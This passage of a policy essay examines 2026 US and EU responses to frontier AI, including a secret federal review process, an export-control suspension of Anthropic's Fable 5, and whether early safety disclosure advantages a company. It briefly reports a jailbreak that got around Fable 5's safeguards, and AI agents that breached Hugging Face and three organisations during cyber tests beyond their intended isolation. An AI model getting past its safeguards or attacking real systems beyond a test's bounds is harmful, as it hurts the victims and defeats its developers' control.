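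A company can decline to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The order does not require a company to prove its model safe before selling it, a requirement that Hassett's comparison with drugs implied. It also does not let officials stop a release if the tests go badly.

This sequence is a better fit than most of the history of state law for the idea that voluntary cooperation forestalls regulation. Axios reported in May that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Officials were discussing compulsory review at the time, and the result was a voluntary process. The evidence would be stronger if an official had said that the companies' cooperation made compulsion unnecessary. Trump's stated objection was that the order might hold back AI, and he could have held that view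 whatever the companies offered.

The order covers cyber abilities but not biological weapons, the subject of the first two classifications. Most of its other provisions concern protecting government systems, banks and utilities. One creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order therefore addresses the danger that Mythos had demonstrated, and covers much less than the companies' own frameworks.

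In Congress, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to Bessent, dated 3 June, that asked what the Treasury was doing to protect banks from cyberattacks that use AI. The letter named Mythos as a model that could "supercharge" attackers' ability to find flaws, but it proposed no threshold for AI models.

### The government's secret criteria

The White House had finalised the voluntary process by the beginning of August. More than a month later it had still not published the details, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even say that one took place. The Center for Democracy & Technology has asked the White House to publish the framework.

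Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government borrowed them from companies. The NSA might have set its threshold close to OpenAI's "Critical" level, or at the level Mythos showed in April. It might instead have relied on its own long experience of attacking and defending computer systems.

Even if the government publishes its criteria, their similarity to a company's threshold may not show that the government copied the company. The executive order allows officials to share assessments with developers, so a company could learn the government's threshold and revise its own published one to match. Dated drafts of the federal criteria from June and July 2026 would be better evidence.

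It is also unclear whether OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra prompted the government to act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for federal review and called the process "productive". He did not say whether the government had used OpenAI's rating or reached its own conclusion. The review may also have had little to do with the rating, since the process was open to any sufficiently capable model.

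### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used a different power to take a model off the market. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* dates the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to 9 June 2026. Anthropic explains in their system card that the two are versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards to block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it.

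Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check each customer's nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone that night. Fortune (2026) also dates the shutdown to late that Friday.

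The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two stages. In a letter dated 26 June, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

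The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed the case, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and the press.

A report from another company, not a new classification by Anthropic, appears to have triggered the government's action. The government said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Gold reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers.

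Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the finding. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. The company had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, and outsiders could not fully check its account because they had not seen the directive.

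Anthropic's earlier disclosures probably made the report more alarming. The company had said publicly that it withheld its Mythos models from general release because of what they could do to software. Once officials believed that Fable 5 users could reach the same abilities, Anthropic's own descriptions gave them a reason to stop that access. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could do what the demonstration showed, the government treated similar abilities differently in the two companies' products. A competitor could conclude that it is safer to say less about the abilities its safeguards block.

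Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. OpenAI, which had agreed to limit GPT-5.6, also said it did not want such government control of access to become the "long-term default".

### When an incident has already happened

Capability classifications concern harm that might occur, but OpenAI's agents caused actual harm when they broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude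 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to the headline of cash.ch's report, they went to OpenAI and Anthropic because of attacks by AI. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that US senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. In both cases, officials demanded answers from a named company about particular events, which is more direct pressure than any classification is known to have produced.

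Governments can act more easily on an incident than on a capability classification because an incident has a date, a victim and a record of what happened. Officials can ask whether the company broke an existing law or promise without first agreeing on what "significant help" means. They still depend partly on disclosure, since much of the public account of the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and investigators it gave access to.

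The European comparison is less clear because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The office might have sent similar requests after the classifications of 2025 and February 2026 if it had had those powers then. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies by September, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

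OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" only days after the AI Office's requests. Officials who paid closer attention to OpenAI that autumn could have been responding to the rating, to the attack or to both.

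## Whether disclosure norms favour the company that published first

Anthropic's warnings about its own models helped change federal policy in 2026, and critics had already accused the company of using such warnings against its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry or company turns rules meant to protect the public to its own benefit.

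A company that publishes first could benefit in three ways. It may already be paying for what a later law requires, so the law costs it little extra. Its competitors may have to address the risks and run the tests it chose. Officials may also trust and consult it more than they do other companies. There is good evidence that Anthropic took on costs early and has had access to officials. But it is only an inference that a law then gave it a cost advantage, or that its disclosures won it the access.

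### Raising rivals' costs

In their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. The rivals then have to charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its prices or take some of their customers. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, whereas a company that sells below cost to ruin a rival has to lose money first.

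Safety rules could favour a large company that published first, because much of the expense of complying is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose that testing models, writing reports and employing compliance staff costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 4% for a company with $500 million. If the larger company was already spending the money voluntarily, a law raises only the smaller one's costs.

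The example mixes two advantages, size and an early start, and only the early start comes from publishing first. Anthropic was much smaller than Google in September 2023, so a burden that favours large companies would have favoured Google more. An early start also loses its value as rivals catch up, and by the time SB 53 passed, Anthropic's main American competitors all had their own frameworks. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, defended his bill on these grounds, saying it would "not require many changes" to what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing (quoted in Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*).

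### Who the laws cover

The state laws exempt most of the small companies that such a strategy would hurt. The laws' main duties and California's civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

It is hard to find a company with revenue just above $500 million. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations came from xAI and OpenAI, which both expected revenues in the billions of dollars. At $3 billion, the $20 million in the example would be about 0.7% of revenue. The count is probably too low, because it relies on outsiders' estimates of computing power and omits Anthropic, which has published a framework to comply with SB 53. Even so, CSIS names no developer with revenue close to $500 million,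 so there may be no company for which the $20 million would be 4% of revenue.

The price of training helps to explain this. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. Ten times as much computation would have cost hundreds of millions at the same prices. A company that can afford that can probably also afford to write reports. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales would escape most of the duties, however capable its model. It would lose the exemption if a large company bought it, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes affiliates' revenue.

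Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. The frontier laws exempt most start-ups, so they are a poor example, but he may have been thinking of the hundreds of other AI bills that states have introduced. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have exempted smaller companies too. That is evidence against a plan to burden start-ups, but not much evidence about Anthropic's intentions towards larger competitors such as OpenAI and Google, which the proposal would have covered.

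European rules are more likely to apply to a smaller rival, because their threshold is ten times lower and doesn't depend on revenue, and the AI Office can add models below it. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that EU officials promised simpler compliance, and perhaps lower administrative costs, to companies that follow the Code of Practice. A company whose framework already resembles the Code should gain most from this. But Mistral agreed to follow the Code although it had not published a framework, and Meta, a far larger company that had published one, refused.

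### Estimates of the cost

The main public estimates of compliance costs come from officials and from people who have taken a position on regulation, not from frontier developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers of powerful models should report every quarter on their training, security and safety tests. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that the agency expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said the real burden would be much higher. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated it at $570,000 to $815,500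 a year for each company. The proposal was based on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act, asked several language models to read the bill as introduced and estimate the work needed to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, and the final act requires less than the bill they read. Still, as an opponent of the bill, Rinehart had little reason to choose a method that would understate the work.

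The table converts these hours into dollars at $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers in a study of privacy rules.

| Estimate | Hours per company | Annual cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports, if 15 companies share the work | 333 | $34,000 | 0.007% |
| RAISE Act as introduced, lowest first-year answer | 1,070 | $108,000 | 0.02% |
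| RAISE Act as introduced, highest first-year answer | 2,810 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| Federal reports, highest outside estimate | Not given | $815,500 | 0.16% |
| Example above | Not given | $20 million | 4% |

These figures mainly measure the work of complying with a rule, and probably leave out most of the cost of testing models and running safeguards. A company that pays for laboratory trials in biology or maintains classifiers would spend far more. But the state laws require neither, so a competitor can comply for much less than Anthropic spends on its own policy, which weakens the cost argument.

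The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, even with the strictest duties then under discussion. The think tank wanted stricter rules and called these costs negligible. The top of the range is about nineteen times the bottom, and if most of the cost is fixed, the higher percentage would fall on the cheapest models, as the theory of raising rivals' costs requires. However, 1.34% is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

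Outside reviews may cost more than reports. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that both G42 and Anthropic had promised to commission such reviews before any state required an audit, so a company that published late can also commit to a practice before the law requires it.

A Massachusetts bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wants from its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal for evaluations every four months that also put Anthropic at odds with other large technology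 companies.

If AI companies were expected to publish regular risk reports and have them all reviewed externally, Anthropic would start with an advantage because it already publishes regular reports. It would also have to pay more than it does now, because its own policy calls for outside review only in certain circumstances. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, it could still gain if its rivals' costs rose more than its own. Outsiders can't tell whether they would without seeing the companies' budgets.

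### Open-weight and foreign developers

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that companies with closed models stand to benefit if officials scrutinise open ones more closely. Amodei argues that a developer who has released the weights can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it accurately describes how the technology works.

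It also shows how an early framework could disadvantage companies that release open-weight models. Anthropic's classifiers screen requests on systems that Anthropic or its partners run, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave such a filter out. If a law adopted those classifiers as its standard of adequate safety, open-weight developers might be unable to comply. None of the three state laws does so, but a future law could.

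Compute thresholds raise a smaller problem. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that they could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that California counts the compute used for later modifications together with that used in the original training. On a broad reading, a company that adapts a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer, though it would have only the lighter duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

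Cheap foreign models may fall outside the state laws entirely. CSIS says that an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another. The drafters probably had the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, but the final act omits the provision. A pending Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing power if the developer's models had cost over $100 million in total during the past year. CSIS thinks this could be aimed at DeepSeek's R1 model, which reportedly cost only $6 million.

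Under the laws now in force or due to take effect, Anthropic's large American competitors bear costs similar to its own, while some of its Chinese competitors may bear none. American companies have a reason to want that changed, whether or not they disclosed early. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models that they can study and modify freely.

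### Whose risks became the agenda

If Anthropic had set the agenda for frontier AI law, the risks in the laws should resemble those in its policy. They do on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control, which is close to the subject of the sabotage report that Anthropic published in October 2025. A company that has already built tests and safeguards for these risks can answer a regulator's questions about them more easily than one that has not.

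The laws match Anthropic's documents poorly in other areas. Every American bill that CSIS compared covers cyberattacks, but neither Anthropic's July 2025 proposal nor the thresholds Anthropic applied to Mythos did. The laws also cover nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic has dropped from its policy. OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks, so OpenAI could claim about as plausibly as Anthropic to have influenced the list of risks in the laws.

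Federal officials had their own list before any of the three state laws passed. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to collect test results on four abilities: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list overlaps with Anthropic's concerns, but that could be because governments and companies shared experts.

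A company could also benefit because the American laws leave out some risks, such as large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code covers. Duties on manipulation would probably fall hardest on companies that run social networks or video platforms, such as Meta and Google, so omitting these duties helps those companies at least as much as it helps Anthropic, which runs neither.

Outside ratings may be a more useful advantage. CSIS reports that the Midas Project, which tracks how well companies keep the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. Those commitments were modelled on Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic had a head start in meeting them. Stelling and colleagues point out that assessments of safety frameworks can help investors judge a company's exposure to AI risks, and help businesses building on a model judge what liabilities they might take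 on. They give no example of an investor or customer who chose Anthropic for this reason.

### Standing with officials

Anthropic has had good access to government. It reportedly briefed senior officials about Mythos before announcing the model, and it took part in negotiations over Illinois's SB 315. But it also spends heavily on politics. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, and that OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that wants stricter oversight of AI.

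*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta, which has refused to sign the EU's Code, spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the first half of the year. Companies can evidently buy access without a reputation for openness, so Anthropic's access does not show that its disclosures helped secure it.

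Having published the first safety framework gave Anthropic little protection in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the government made new deals with other frontier developers. The dispute was not about disclosure, so it does not show that disclosure harms a company's standing.

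### The lobbying of July 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each put a model through government review before releasing it widely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes a confused process involving threats of export controls and talks with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. The White House planned to settle the procedure by 1 August.

Citing unnamed sources, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying to widen the range of models that would need review, so that "lagging competitors like Meta and SpaceXAI" (formerly xAI) would have to comply too. They also discussed a test of models' abilities in cybersecurity and other sensitive tasks to decide which models needed a longer review. Some of the rivals disagreed and wanted the government to concentrate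 on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they considered the most capable and therefore the most in need of review.

The process was voluntary, but after the government's recent actions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, a company might reasonably have thought it risky to refuse.

Someone who suspects regulatory capture would say that the two leaders wanted to slow down companies trying to catch up. A 30-day review costs a company a month of sales, and that loss is harder on a rival that is behind. The administration voiced a similar suspicion when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

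The same lobbying can be read as a request for equal treatment. If only OpenAI and Anthropic submit their models, they lose a month each time, and a less careful company can reach customers first with a similar product. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores argues that companies are penalized for being reasonable in a race to market, and that minimum standards in New York's cybersecurity rules had already solved the same problem there. He wrote the RAISE Act and was defending it, but he was not speaking for either company.

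The correct reading depends on how the government selects models for review. A capability test would exempt a model while it was weak and cover it once it became dangerous, whoever made it. A rule that named particular companies, or set the threshold low enough to cover models with no unusual abilities, would delay competitors without making anyone safer. The reported interest in a capability test supports the equal-treatment reading, while the reported aim of reaching particular rivals supports the capture reading. The government's criteria are still secret, so outsiders cannot check what the two companies obtained.

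Neither reading shows much about the benefit of publishing first. OpenAI published its framework after Anthropic but had the same interest in July, because both companies were ahead in capability and had already been through a review.

### What the first discloser pays

Publishing first also has disadvantages, partly because later companies can reuse the work. Suppose designing a good test for a dangerous ability costs $5 million and running it costs $1 million. The company that invents and publishes the test pays $6 million, and each competitor that copies it pays $1 million. Something similar happened with the frameworks. Amodei and a co-founder spent months on Anthropic's, and later companies could start from a published example or from METR's drafts.

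Voluntary promises can also be used to argue for laws that a company may not want. After Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others said they would follow the EU's Code, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited that decision in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* as proof that objections to their New York bill were absurd. Senator Wiener had similarly used OpenAI's public commitments against it when it opposed SB 1047.

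Critics can also use a detailed report against the company that published it. The California Assembly's staff took the examples of dangerous behaviour in their analysis from system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to publish. A company that had run the same tests without publishing the results would not have appeared in the analysis.

California can fine a large developer for false statements, so a company that says more about its safeguards takes on more legal risk, though this risk is mostly untested. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on promises in OpenAI's own framework. But the laws now require every large developer to publish a framework, so the risk no longer falls only on companies that publish voluntarily.

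Officials and the public may also hold a company to the standard it has set. Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos probably counted against it when the government suspended Fable 5. When Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October, Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that a company long seen as promoting safety found itself on the defensive. No other leading developer had proposed such a bill, so it is hard to say whether a less outspoken company would have faced less backlash for the same one.

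Failing to disclose can also hurt a company, as when journalists and researchers criticised Google and xAI in 2025 for missing or late reports. Those companies still released their models on time, whereas Anthropic temporarily lost the use of Fable 5. One case is not enough to tell whether disclosure usually hurts a company more than silence, particularly since another company's report set off the suspension.
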